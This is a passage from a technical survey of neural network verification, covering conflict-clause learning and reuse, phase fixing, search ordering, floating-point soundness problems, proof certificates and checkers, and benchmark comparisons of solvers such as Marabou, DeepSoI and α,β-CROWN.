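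BICCOS stores the same kind of fact as a linear inequality, here t1 + t3 ≥ 1. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes PICID, a clause-learning method now in Marabou. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. PICID finds such a sum and keeps only the splits that contribute to it.

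In DPLL(T), the standard design for SMT solvers, a SAT solver makes the true-or-false choices by searching for values that satisfy a list of clauses. NeuralSAT applies this design to neural networks, where the choices are ReLU phases. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, describe its loop:

1. Choose a ReLU and a phase for it.
2. Use the stored clauses to derive the phases of other ReLUs.
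3. Use bound propagation and linear programming to check whether the property can still fail.
4. If it can't, work out which choices caused the conflict, store a clause and backtrack.

Their own solver, VeriStable, extends NeuralSAT. After each choice, it looks for more ReLUs whose phases are settled. It also explores branches in parallel and sometimes restarts, abandoning the current tree but keeping the clauses. In their worked example, the solver splits a ReLU at the root, refutes the inactive half, and learns a clause that makes this ReLU active. The clause adds nothing to the current tree, where only the active half remains, but after a restart the solver doesn't have to split that ReLU again. VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT. That figure reflects all three changes together, so it doesn't show how much the clauses contributed.

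### From one query to a narrower one

People often run many similar queries on one network, for example to find the largest ε at which an image keeps its label. Elsaleh and colleagues worked out when a conflict from one query remains valid in another. Both queries must concern the same network, and the second query's input region and bad-output region must each lie inside the first's. Any solution of the second query then also solves the first, so a combination of phases with no solution in the first has none in the second.

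Query U is query S with an extra condition on z, so conflicts from S are valid for U, but conflicts from U may not be valid for S. In U, the solver refutes both phases of the first ReLU. If it reused these two conflicts in S, it would answer UNSAT and miss the counterexample x = 0.9.

The Marabou implementation starts each new query by loading the inherited clauses into a SAT solver. At every node, after the usual bound tightening, it gives the SAT solver the phases fixed so far. If they contradict the clauses, Marabou drops the node. Otherwise the clauses may imply further phases, which Marabou adds as constraints.

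Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

- **Robustness radius.** A search similar to binary search narrows down the largest safe ε for 1,000 MNIST images, to within 0.001.
- **Input splitting.** If a query times out, Marabou halves its widest input range and tries each half with 1.5 times the time limit. The queries concern a controller for spacecraft docking.
- **Explanations.** The solver looks for a small set of pixels in a traffic-sign image that guarantees the predicted label however the other pixels change.

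In the table, an effect means that inherited clauses either eliminated a node or fixed a phase. All figures except the numbers solved are averages per task.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts stored | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting | 84.1 s, 489 of 491 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
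| Explanations | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

Reuse made computing the robustness radius 1.35 times faster and input splitting 1.92 times faster. No overall speed-up is given for explanations, but reuse usually shrank the pixel set faster after about the first 20 seconds. The gain was largest where stored conflicts were most useful. They had an effect about once for every five conflicts in input splitting, compared with once for every 13 for the robustness radius and once for every 40 for explanations.

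All the reusable conflicts in these tasks come from queries that ended in SAT or a timeout. If a query is UNSAT, every narrower query is too, so the search does not run those afterward. For example, after UNSAT at some ε, it tries only larger values, for which the conflicts found at ε are not valid.

Some of the speed-up may come from another change Elsaleh and colleagues made to Marabou, which lets it keep the encoded network between queries instead of rebuilding it. They do not say whether the version without reuse also had this change. The effect could be largest for input splitting, where the first attempt at each query lasts only five seconds.

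### A phase that holds in both halves

Lookahead, which simulates splits in order to rank them, can also settle phases for the real search. Suppose the solver simulates a split and computes bounds on another neuron's b in each half. Every solution lies in one of the two halves, so the smaller of the two lower bounds is valid for the whole query, and so is the larger of the two upper bounds. If these combined bounds rule out one phase of the neuron's ReLU, the solver can fix the other without a split. (Below the root of the search tree, this holds only for the subproblem being split.)

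For example, add a third ReLU to the two-ReLU network, with b3 = 1.5 − a1 − a2. Interval arithmetic puts b3 between −0.5 and 1.5, so this ReLU is unstable. If the first ReLU is active, then x ≥ 0 and a2 = 0, so b3 lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If the first ReLU is inactive, then a1 = 0 and b3 has the same bounds. The third ReLU must be active in either case, so the solver never has to split it.

Davis and colleagues state this as a theorem. (Their proof sketch swaps the two cases and takes the larger lower bound, which would be wrong, but the theorem and the algorithm are correct on both points.) They tested phase fixing by switching it off in Marabou, with BaBSR as the base rule. Phase fixing made no real difference on the NAP queries. On NN4Sys, it cut the average time from 147.6 to 114.9 seconds but didn't change the number of solved queries. BaBSR without lookahead took 127.1 seconds, so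 lookahead saved time on this benchmark only because of the phases it fixed.

Davis and colleagues left phase fixing out of α,β-CROWN. They say adding it would make α,β-CROWN unsound, because α-CROWN's bounds on later neurons can become looser when the bounds on earlier ones become tighter. This can happen with CROWN's usual rule, which takes a ≥ b as the lower line if b's upper bound u is larger than |l|, where l is its lower bound, and a ≥ 0 otherwise. With bounds of −1 and 0.9 on b, the rule gives a ≥ 0. If the solver raises the lower bound to −0.8, the rule switches to a ≥ b, which only gives a ≥ −0.8.

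But this affects only how tight the combined bound is. Each half's bound is valid for every solution in that half, however the solver computed it, so the combined bound is valid for all solutions and the answer stays correct. If the combined bound is looser than the one the solver already had, the solver can keep the old one. DeepPoly normally chooses its lower line by the same rule, and Davis and colleagues use phase fixing with DeepPoly in Marabou.

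Later work supports this. Davis and Wu prove that the combined bound is valid and use it in α,β-CROWN, where it tightened about 0.25 to 0.35 bounds per neuron tested. Looser bounds after a split also seem to be rare. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that α,β-CROWN's bound on the margin got worse from one node to the next in 0.1% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the network.

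### Testing every ReLU before the search

Conflict clauses become available only after the solver has refuted something. Davis and Wu instead look for facts in advance. Before the search starts, their method fixes each unstable ReLU first active and then inactive, and runs a quick round of bound tightening each time. In Marabou this is one pass of DeepPoly and a simplex check of at most 400 pivots. The results can be of three kinds:

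- If the bounds contradict each other, the ReLU must be in its other phase throughout the query.
- If they settle another ReLU, the solver stores an implication, such as "if ReLU 1 is inactive, ReLU 3 is active".
- The bounds from a ReLU's two phases combine into bounds for the whole query, as in the phase-fixing theorem.

A SAT solver checks the stored facts at every node, and the facts also help shorten new conflicts. Suppose the solver refutes a branch in which ReLU 1 is inactive and ReLUs 3 and 4 are active. By the implication above, ReLU 3 must be active when ReLU 1 is inactive, so the conflict needs to include only the phases of ReLUs 1 and 4. If a conflict shrinks to a single phase, the solver has fixed that ReLU for the whole query, and it tests the remaining unstable ReLUs again once no splits remain.

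The table compares Marabou, already using PICID, with and without these additions. The limit was 20 minutes per query.

| Benchmark | UNSAT before | UNSAT after | SAT before | SAT after | Timeouts before | Timeouts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 | 40 | 15 |
| MNIST | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 | 122 | 85 |
| SafeNLP (language networks) | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 | 238 | 235 |

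The gains in UNSAT answers are large, up to 34% on MNIST. They are much smaller in α,β-CROWN, which already had BICCOS. UNSAT answers there rose from 405 to 414 over four groups of 200 image queries.

Davis and Wu count how often each component succeeded, but they do not switch components off one at a time. In Marabou, more than 90% of attempts to shorten conflicts succeeded, while the check at each node eliminated only about 1% of nodes. The combined bounds tightened hundreds of values per query on the aircraft and MNIST networks but only about three on SafeNLP, so the extra UNSAT answers on SafeNLP probably came from the clauses.

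The 21 lost SAT answers on SafeNLP are harder to explain. Davis and Wu attribute them to chance, because the additions change the search order and so may delay reaching a counterexample. But the average number of nodes on SAT queries also rose from 503 to 994 on the aircraft networks, although it fell on MNIST. Repeated runs with different random seeds would show whether the loss is systematic.

### Which branch to visit next

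The order of the search matters more for SAT queries because one counterexample is enough to end them. Suppose 1,000 subproblems are waiting and just one contains a counterexample. The solver might examine it first or last. If none of them contains one, the solver has to refute all 1,000 in any order. (Order can still affect an UNSAT query a little when early branches yield facts that eliminate later ones.)

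Oliva, which Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, introduced, visits the most suspicious subproblem first. It uses the lower bound on the margin, which is negative for every subproblem still open:

```
score = λ · depth/n  +  (1 − λ) · bound/(lowest bound)        n = number of ReLUs
```

A more negative bound suggests a worse violation. Depth matters because deeper subproblems have fewer relaxed ReLUs, so a negative bound there is less likely to be a false alarm. On large networks, however, depth has almost no influence. In a network with 6,244 ReLUs, a subproblem 20 levels down gains only 0.0016 from its depth when λ = 0.5, the value Zhang and colleagues use.

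One version of Oliva always follows the branch with the higher score. The other sometimes picks a branch at random, mostly early in the search, in case the scores are misleading. On 690 image queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds, the first version solved 539 and the second 510. A baseline that used the same bounds and splitting rule but visited subproblems in the order it created them solved 276. As expected, Oliva was faster on queries with counterexamples and took about as long as the baseline on proofs.

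Ren and colleagues later ran Oliva and α,β-CROWN on 500 queries about the same five networks. Oliva found more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN (44 against 7) but completed fewer proofs (284 against 364). The tools also compute bounds differently, so search order explains at most part of the difference. Many solvers also run an attack first. In Davis and Wu's tests of α,β-CROWN, the attack found every counterexample that the solver reported, so a better search order would have helped only with counterexamples that the attack missed.

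Ren and colleagues' method, BMiner, saves time on proofs by skipping nodes. Along a path down the tree, the bound on the margin usually rises with each split until it becomes positive and the solver can stop. An ordinary solver computes the bound at every node on the path. BMiner computes it at the start of the path and then 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 splits below the start. Once the bound is positive, BMiner searches between the last two points. If the bound first becomes positive after 13 splits, this takes 9 bound computations instead of 14. A second version extrapolates from the bounds already computed. If the bound is −2 at the root and −1.2 after four splits, it next tests the node ten splits below the root.

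Jumping ahead is safe even if the bound does not rise steadily, because a positive bound refutes everything below that node. But BMiner must choose several ReLUs at once, without updating their scores after each split. The extrapolating version took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network, and up to 16.7% more in the worst case. The first version saved only about 4%. Most of the gain comes from long paths, so trees with short paths benefit little. Ren and colleagues leave the ordering of paths to future work, and BMiner could perhaps use Oliva's scores for this.

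### When stored facts cost more than they save

Stored facts don't help with a query that the solver can answer without splitting. In the spacecraft task, 189 of the original 680 queries needed no input splitting, and Elsaleh and colleagues excluded them from the comparison. In the explanation task, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. Even for those 70, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead in the first 20 seconds, while the version with reuse was still recording conflicts.

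Long conflicts are also wasteful. Elsaleh and colleagues store every phase choice on the path to a refuted node, including irrelevant ones, so many of their clauses rarely apply. Shortening the clauses takes extra analysis, but Davis and Wu's results suggest that much of this can be done with little computation by using implications.

Testing every ReLU in advance takes the most time. On MNIST, the tests took Marabou a median of 38 seconds and a mean of 135. Without them, Marabou needed an average of only 12.8 seconds for the UNSAT queries it solved, so on a typical one of these the tests would take longer than the proof. It would make sense to try an ordinary search for a minute and test the ReLUs only if that fails. On the aircraft networks, the median testing time was under four seconds, so there is less reason to delay the tests.

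A series of queries could also share this work. Davis and Wu suggest carrying their implications from one query to the next, but they have not tried it. As with conflicts, the later queries would have to be narrower, so the series could start with the widest region to keep whatever the solver learns there valid for the rest.

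## Checking that the answer is right

Clause learning, phase fixing and similar shortcuts make a solver more complicated, and a bug in any of them can produce a wrong answer. Rounding errors can too, because most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the input it comes with through the network, but an UNSAT answer comes with no evidence unless the solver also records a proof.

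### Replaying a counterexample

You can check a SAT answer by running the network on the input values from the reported solution and testing whether the input is in the allowed region and the output is in the bad region. This test does not use the solver's own values for b, a and the outputs.

The test can fail even if the solver has no bugs. Linear-program solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than a small tolerance, often about 10⁻⁶, so DeepSoI has to count a cost of that size as zero. On query S, which requires y ≥ 0.8, a solver could return x = 0.7999995, a1 = 0.8 and a2 = 0. With the first ReLU active and the second inactive, the cost is a1 + a2 − x = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which counts as zero. But the real network outputs 0.7999995 for this x, so x is not a counterexample.

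Simplex makes such near misses fairly likely because it stops at corners of the feasible region, where several constraints hold with equality, so the reported output is often exactly on the edge of the bad region. Errors can also grow through a deep network. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first hidden layer becomes 0.1 if five later layers each multiply it by 10.

If the test fails, the solver can fix every ReLU to its phase in the current activation pattern and solve one more linear program, which pushes the output as far into the bad region as possible. On query S this gives x = 1 and y = 1, a counterexample well inside the bad region. If the largest violation is only about 10⁻⁶, the solver should keep searching, since a failed test does not prove UNSAT.

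A counterexample can also violate the property on one computer but not on another. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that rounding sometimes made the same input give different outputs on different hardware, so some inputs that violated the property during a tool's run no longer did so on the evaluation machine. Counterexamples that violate the property by a larger margin are less likely to have this problem.

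### Drift in the tableau

Reluplex can need millions of pivots on a large network, and rounding errors can build up along the way. It therefore measures how far its numbers have drifted. After every 5,000 pivots, it takes the current values of the variables that were non-basic at the start and uses the original equations to compute the others:

```
drift = Σ | current value − value from the original equations |
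        (over the variables that were basic at the start)
```

If the drift exceeds 10⁻⁶, Reluplex rebuilds the tableau by starting from the original one and pivoting to the same set of basic variables. This takes far fewer pivots than the search did, so it adds less rounding error. Most of the aircraft experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

These checks raise confidence in the answers but do not guarantee soundness. A small drift means the current values nearly satisfy the original equations, but it does not prove that every coefficient in the current tableau is accurate, and an UNSAT answer depends on those coefficients. Rebuilding the tableau also does not undo bounds the solver has already derived from an inaccurate row.

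### Wrong answers on record

Rounding has led verifiers to certify networks that were not robust. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes a mixed-integer encoding to Gurobi. They used 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, adjusted so that MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, and ran the networks with five standard methods of computing convolutions. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method, they found an image within ε of the adjusted one that got a different label, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. One fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

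Jia and Rinard chose inputs with margins close to zero, so these numbers do not measure the error rate on ordinary queries. They do show that someone who wants to fool a verifier can look for such inputs. CROWN, with its looser bounds, could not prove robustness for any of the borderline MNIST images, so the looseness served as a safety margin. But Jia and Rinard constructed a network on which rounding made CROWN give a wrong answer.

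Competitions also record wrong answers, though mainly when tools disagree. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues made a strict count, in which a counterexample was valid only if it violated the property on the evaluation machine, and a tolerant count, in which it could fall short by up to 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of incorrect results on the main set of benchmarks, including SAT answers without a valid counterexample.

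| Tool | Strict count | Tolerant count |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

SobolBox's numbers are unsurprising, because it samples inputs and its UNSAT answers are openly described as unsound. For every tool, the increase in the second column equals the drop in accepted UNSAT answers. The extra errors are therefore UNSAT answers that conflict with a borderline counterexample, and some of these answers may be correct in exact arithmetic. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors under either count, but a wrong UNSAT answer usually goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

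*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with known counterexamples, chosen so that common attacks fail to find them. An UNSAT answer to a query that has a known counterexample must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Its networks are fairly small, but Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition's version adds a residual network.

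The 2025 competition also included a benchmark that turns 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks, much as the hardness proof described earlier does. The right answer is known for all 100 formulas, of which 50 are satisfiable and 50 are unsatisfiable. Such tests can reveal bugs, but they can't show that a particular UNSAT answer is correct.

### A certificate for half of query U

The weighted sums that PICID uses to shorten conflicts also let a user check an UNSAT answer from a linear program without trusting the solver. By Farkas' lemma, the constraints have no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 0.3. The inequalities must all point the same way and have weights of at least 0, while equations can have any weight. The list of weights is a certificate, and checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

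Query U requires y ≥ 0.8 and −0.5 ≤ z ≤ 0.5, where y = a1 + a2 and z = a1 − a2. Suppose the solver splits the first ReLU. In the inactive half, a1 = 0, and this certificate proves UNSAT:

```
1 × ( a1 + a2 ≥  0.8 )      from y ≥ 0.8
1 × ( a1 − a2 ≥ −0.5 )      from z ≥ −0.5
2 × (     −a1 ≥  0   )      from a1 = 0
sum:        0 ≥  0.3
```

Marabou stores shorter certificates, which contain weights only for the equations. Here the equations are y − a1 − a2 = 0 and z − a1 + a2 = 0, each with weight −1. Their weighted sum is 2·a1 − y − z = 0, which is a rearrangement of the row a1 = (y + z)/2 from the Reluplex example. A checker then looks up the bounds that make the left side as large as possible, which gives 2·0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3. Since the left side can never reach 0, the constraints have no solution.

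The proof for the active half also needs the fact that the second ReLU is inactive there. The step from b2 ≤ 0 to a2 ≤ 0 depends on the ReLU, so no weighted sum of the linear equations can justify it. Marabou records this step as a *lemma*, with a certificate for b2 ≤ 0 and the name of the ReLU rule that then gives a2 ≤ 0. Weights of −1 and 1 on the two equations then give 2·a2 − y + z = 0, whose left side is again at most −0.3.

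### A tree of certificates

These pieces form a proof tree for the whole query:

```
query U
├─ ReLU 1 inactive:  weights (−1, −1)
└─ ReLU 1 active:    lemma a2 ≤ 0, weights (−1, 1)
```

Since splitting loses no solutions, the certificates for the two halves prove that U has no solutions. In a larger tree, the same argument applies at every split, from the leaves up to the root.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added such proofs to Marabou. Their checker works through the tree as follows:

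1. It confirms that the root matches the query.
2. At each split, it checks that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, and updates the bounds for each branch.
3. It checks that each lemma follows from one of the permitted rules.
4. At each leaf, it forms the weighted sum and checks that it can't reach 0.

The checker never has to choose a split, pivot or divide, so it is much simpler than the solver.

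The solver can build the certificates during the search. Every tableau row is a weighted sum of the original equations, so the solver only has to track the weights. A long search may tighten bounds thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each change would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues therefore store one list of weights for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and overwrite a list when its bound improves. When a lower bound exceeds an upper bound, subtracting one list from the other gives the certificate.

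The tree itself can still be huge, because proof size depends on the number of splits, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Short proofs for every UNSAT query would imply NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

### Proof production in practice

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 180 queries about the aircraft networks, of which 113 were UNSAT. For 97 of those 113, every leaf of the proof passed the checker. Across all the proofs, which had more than 1.46 million leaves, the checker rejected the certificates at 77. The SMT solver cvc5 confirmed that each of these 77 leaves was UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers there were right even though its certificates were wrong, probably because of rounding. When a certificate fails, only that leaf needs to be rechecked, which is much easier than solving the original query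 with a slower and more precise solver.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the query. But Isac and colleagues turned off the bound-tightening components that did not yet support proof production, and the 5.7% does not appear to include the resulting slowdown. Marabou also simplified each query before it started recording the proof, so checking the proof could miss a mistake made at that stage.

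Isac and colleagues used Marabou's own simplex engine. They do not say whether DeepSoI was running or whether an outside solver such as Gurobi could supply the certificates. In principle, DeepSoI should be compatible with Farkas certificates, because it changes only the objective and the certificates depend only on the constraints. However, if the solver reached an UNSAT answer by trying every pattern, it would need a proof for each pattern that the objective can't reach 0. The solver could avoid this by splitting instead. An outside solver would have to return the certificate's weights in a form that Marabou could translate into its own equations.

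DeepPoly is a clearer obstacle, because a proof would have to justify the lines that DeepPoly places around each ReLU. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) still lists abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes DeepPoly, as future work. Until that is possible, anyone who wants a proof from Marabou has to do without one of its main sources of tight bounds.

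### A checker proved correct

The 2022 checker is a C++ program without a correctness proof, and it uses floating-point arithmetic itself. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe an alternative in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, first released in 2024 and published in 2025. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write the checker and prove it correct in the same system. Imandra also computes with exact numbers, so the check involves no rounding.

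They proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no assignment satisfies the query at its root. At a leaf, this follows from the half of Farkas' lemma by which a valid certificate rules out any solution. For a split, they proved that every solution of the query remains a solution in at least one branch. Induction on the tree then gives the theorem. Users still have to trust Imandra itself and the program that translated the network into a query.

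The checker accepted all 456 proofs in the tests, which used a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Network | Solving in Marabou | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot controller | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Exact checking took nearly five times as long as solving, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ check. Desmartin and colleagues think faster data structures would help, since the current version stores everything in lists. They tested only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes. They also turned off the lemmas that derive bounds from ReLUs, because the verified checker doesn't support those lemmas yet. On query U, Marabou would then have to split the second ReLU in the active half instead of using the lemma a2 ≤ 0.

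### Smaller proofs

Marabou records lemmas as soon as it derives them, and many never contribute to a contradiction. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove the unused lemmas by working backwards from each leaf. The signs in the weighted sum show which bounds the certificate uses. The solver looks up the lemmas used to derive those bounds, then the lemmas those depend on, and so on. It can delete any unused lemma once it has finished the part of the tree where the lemma applies.

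A second step removes lemmas that a certificate uses but does not need. If the maximum of the weighted sum is well below 0, the solver can replace some tightened bounds with the original ones and still have a contradiction. The lemma in query U must stay, because the original bound a2 ≤ 1 would raise the maximum from −0.3 to 1.7.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues tested several versions of this. The table shows averages for the version that removes lemmas with the most dependencies first. Proof size is the total number of certificates for leaves and lemmas, and solving times include SAT queries.

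| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Solving before (s) | Solving after (s) | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks | 302,021 | 53,145 | 266.0 | 288.4 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Control-system certificates | 163,592 | 51,493 | 87.0 | 104.6 | 13.8 | 2.8 |
| MNIST (CORA) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,277.9 | 1,405.7 | 1,633.5 | 365.3 |
| Wine types (MaxLeaky) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
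| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Language networks (SafeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

On the MNIST network, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. Minimising the proofs cut checking time by about 1,270 seconds per query and added about 130 seconds of solving time. The times before minimisation are for Marabou with proof production already on, so they do not show the full extra time needed to get a proof.

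Memory matters at least as much as time. With a limit of 16 gigabytes, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 aircraft queries and proved 82 UNSAT. When only the unused lemmas were removed, no query ran out of memory and 107 were proved UNSAT. The version in the table produced smaller proofs on average, but it still ran out of memory on 20 queries and proved only 96 UNSAT. Removing only the unused lemmas therefore looks like the better first choice when memory is limited.

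Few verifiers produce proofs, and the competition does not yet require them. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the query has no solution, but the query may not express what its author meant. If someone mistypes the input region so that a lower bound exceeds an upper bound, every query about it is UNSAT, whatever the network does. A simple safeguard is to run the query once without the output condition. The answer should be SAT, because any permitted input is then a solution. A property can also be valid but too weak, for example if it covers only one of the nine wrong labels.

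Even when the property is right, the answer applies only to the network in the query, which computes with real numbers. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues note that verifiers assume an ideal mathematical implementation, and that modelling a specific deployed implementation remains a challenge. A deployed network rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. An exact proof checker would catch errors in MIPVerify's calculations, but it would not rule out a label change caused by rounding in the deployed network.

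Jia and Rinard warn that proving the property for a slightly larger ε, or with a small margin on the output, guarantees nothing unless the margin covers the rounding errors of both the verifier and the deployed program. If the proof has been checked, the margin only has to cover the deployed program's errors. Those errors must still be bounded, and the bound may no longer hold if an engineer switches to a faster convolution method or less precise hardware.

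Another option is a quantised network, which restricts weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the rounding errors, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the errors. The verifier then analyses the same function that the deployed network computes, but the developer has to train and verify a quantised network from the start.

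## Choosing a solver: what the comparisons show

Evidence about whole solvers comes from two sources that barely overlap. In 2022, Wu and colleagues compared DeepSoI with other methods on CPUs. The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers that now run mostly on GPUs. Marabou, the solver that contains DeepSoI, is not in the 2025 or 2026 rankings, so readers can judge its current standing only indirectly.

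### The 2022 test of DeepSoI

Wu and colleagues ran 90 queries on each of 11 networks. Every run had one thread, 8 gigabytes of memory and an hour of processor time. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries test whether small pixel changes can produce a particular wrong label. The Taxi networks estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre of the taxiway, and their queries test whether small pixel changes can shift that estimate by more than a set amount. In the traffic-sign queries (GTSR), a simulated haze covers the image and only the haze's strength varies.

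The table shows how many of the 90 queries each method solved. "Mixed-integer" means Gurobi solving an encoding with one 0/1 variable per ReLU. "No SoI" is the ordinary search loop with the split-and-conquer rule. The methods in the last three columns add a search that minimises the sum of infeasibilities. All five methods start from the same DeepPoly bounds.

| Network | ReLUs | Mixed-integer | No SoI | DeepSoI, split-and-conquer rule | DeepSoI, pseudo-impact | Walksat variant, pseudo-impact |
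|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 512 | 77 | 47 | 66 | 70 | 68 |
| MNIST 2 | 1,024 | 29 | 24 | 36 | 31 | 31 |
| MNIST 3 | 1,536 | 23 | 21 | 34 | 35 | 33 |
| Taxi 1 | 688 | 90 | 61 | 80 | 89 | 90 |
| Taxi 2 | 2,048 | 40 | 2 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| Taxi 3 | 2,752 | 89 | 64 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 base | 1,226 | 76 | 26 | 69 | 73 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10 wide | 4,804 | 38 | 18 | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10 deep | 5,196 | 30 | 21 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
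| GTSR 1 | 600 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| GTSR 2 | 2,784 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total as printed | | 673 | 463 | 711 | 730 | 721 |

(Four of the printed totals differ from the sums of their columns by one or two. The FSB comparison gives higher ReLU counts for what appear to be the same three CIFAR-10 networks.)

The cleanest comparison is between "No SoI" and DeepSoI with the split-and-conquer rule, because they differ only in the step at each node. Adding DeepSoI raised the number of solved queries from 463 to 711, with gains on all nine networks where No SoI had left queries unsolved. The largest gain was on Taxi 2, from 2 to 70. But No SoI is a weak baseline, since Gurobi solved 210 more queries than it did when given the whole problem.

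DeepSoI with pseudo-impact solved more queries than Gurobi overall, but most of its lead comes from two networks. It solved 31 more queries on Taxi 2 and 21 more on the deep CIFAR-10 network. On the other nine networks combined, it solved 608 and Gurobi solved 602. Gurobi solved more queries on four of those nine, three of which have fewer than 1,300 ReLUs. Network size does not fully explain the results, since both methods solved nearly all the queries on Taxi 3, which has more ReLUs than Taxi 2.

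Gurobi looks much better here than in the 2017 aircraft test, probably in part because this encoding uses computed bounds instead of one very large constant.

The choice of splitting rule mattered less than the use of DeepSoI. By the printed totals, pseudo-impact solved 19 more queries than the split-and-conquer rule, nine of them on Taxi 1. The split-and-conquer rule solved five more on MNIST 2, according to the paper's table, although the text places that lead on MNIST 1. A portfolio that ran both versions side by side, with one thread each, solved 742 queries.

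DeepSoI can also slow down easy queries. On GTSR 1, the plain search and DeepSoI with pseudo-impact both solved all 90 queries, so their average times are comparable. The plain search averaged 27 seconds per query and DeepSoI averaged 169. On GTSR 2, the averages were 50 seconds for the plain search and 116 for DeepSoI.

### PeregriNN and ERAN

PeregriNN, which minimises an approximate measure of ReLU violation, supported only fully connected networks, so Wu and colleagues ran it only on the three MNIST networks. It solved 64, 31 and 26 queries on them, while DeepSoI with pseudo-impact solved 70, 31 and 35. On the second network, where both solved 31, PeregriNN took about three times as long in total. These results favour DeepSoI's exact measure, but the solvers also use different bounds and splitting rules.

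ERAN with DeepPoly solved 663 queries, and a version with k-ReLU's multi-neuron constraints solved 645. With a one-hour limit on one core, the tighter bounds therefore did not save enough time to offset the time spent computing them. ERAN with DeepPoly led under short time limits and also beat DeepSoI on three of the 11 networks.

ERAN's results are close to those of the mixed-integer encoding. ERAN solved 40 queries on Taxi 2 and 31 on the deep CIFAR-10 network, where the encoding solved 40 and 30. ERAN also relies on Gurobi, so its results add little independent evidence. The clearest difference is on GTSR 2, where ERAN solved 78 queries and the encoding solved all 90.

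With two threads, ERAN solved 673 queries and the portfolio solved 742. Most of the portfolio's advantage was on satisfiable queries, which fits the design of DeepSoI, since it searches for a counterexample at every node. On unsatisfiable queries, both solvers handled most quickly, and each solved a few that the other missed.

The main limit of the 2022 evidence is that it leaves out verifiers that run on graphics processors, including α,β-CROWN. Wu and colleagues wanted to compare programs on the same kind of hardware, and they say they were not claiming to outperform every current solver. That was a fair way to test the idea, but anyone choosing a solver today also needs a comparison with the excluded tools.

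### How α,β-CROWN differs

α,β-CROWN also splits a query into cases, but it replaces most of the linear programs with bound propagation. It keeps a batch of subproblems on the graphics processor and computes a lower bound on the margin for all of them at once.

The α in the name refers to the adjustable lower lines of the ReLU relaxation. The β handles splits. Suppose the solver has made the first ReLU of the two-ReLU network active, so a1 = x and x ≥ 0, and it needs a lower bound on z = a1 − a2. The top side of the second ReLU's triangle gives a2 ≤ (1 − x)/2, and therefore:

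```
z  ≥  x − (1 − x)/2  =  1.5x − 0.5
```

Over the original range of x, from −1 to 1, the smallest value of the right-hand side is −2, at x = −1. But x = −1 does not belong to this half. Since x is never negative here, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid:

```
z  ≥  1.5x − 0.5 − βx  =  −0.5      when β = 1.5
```

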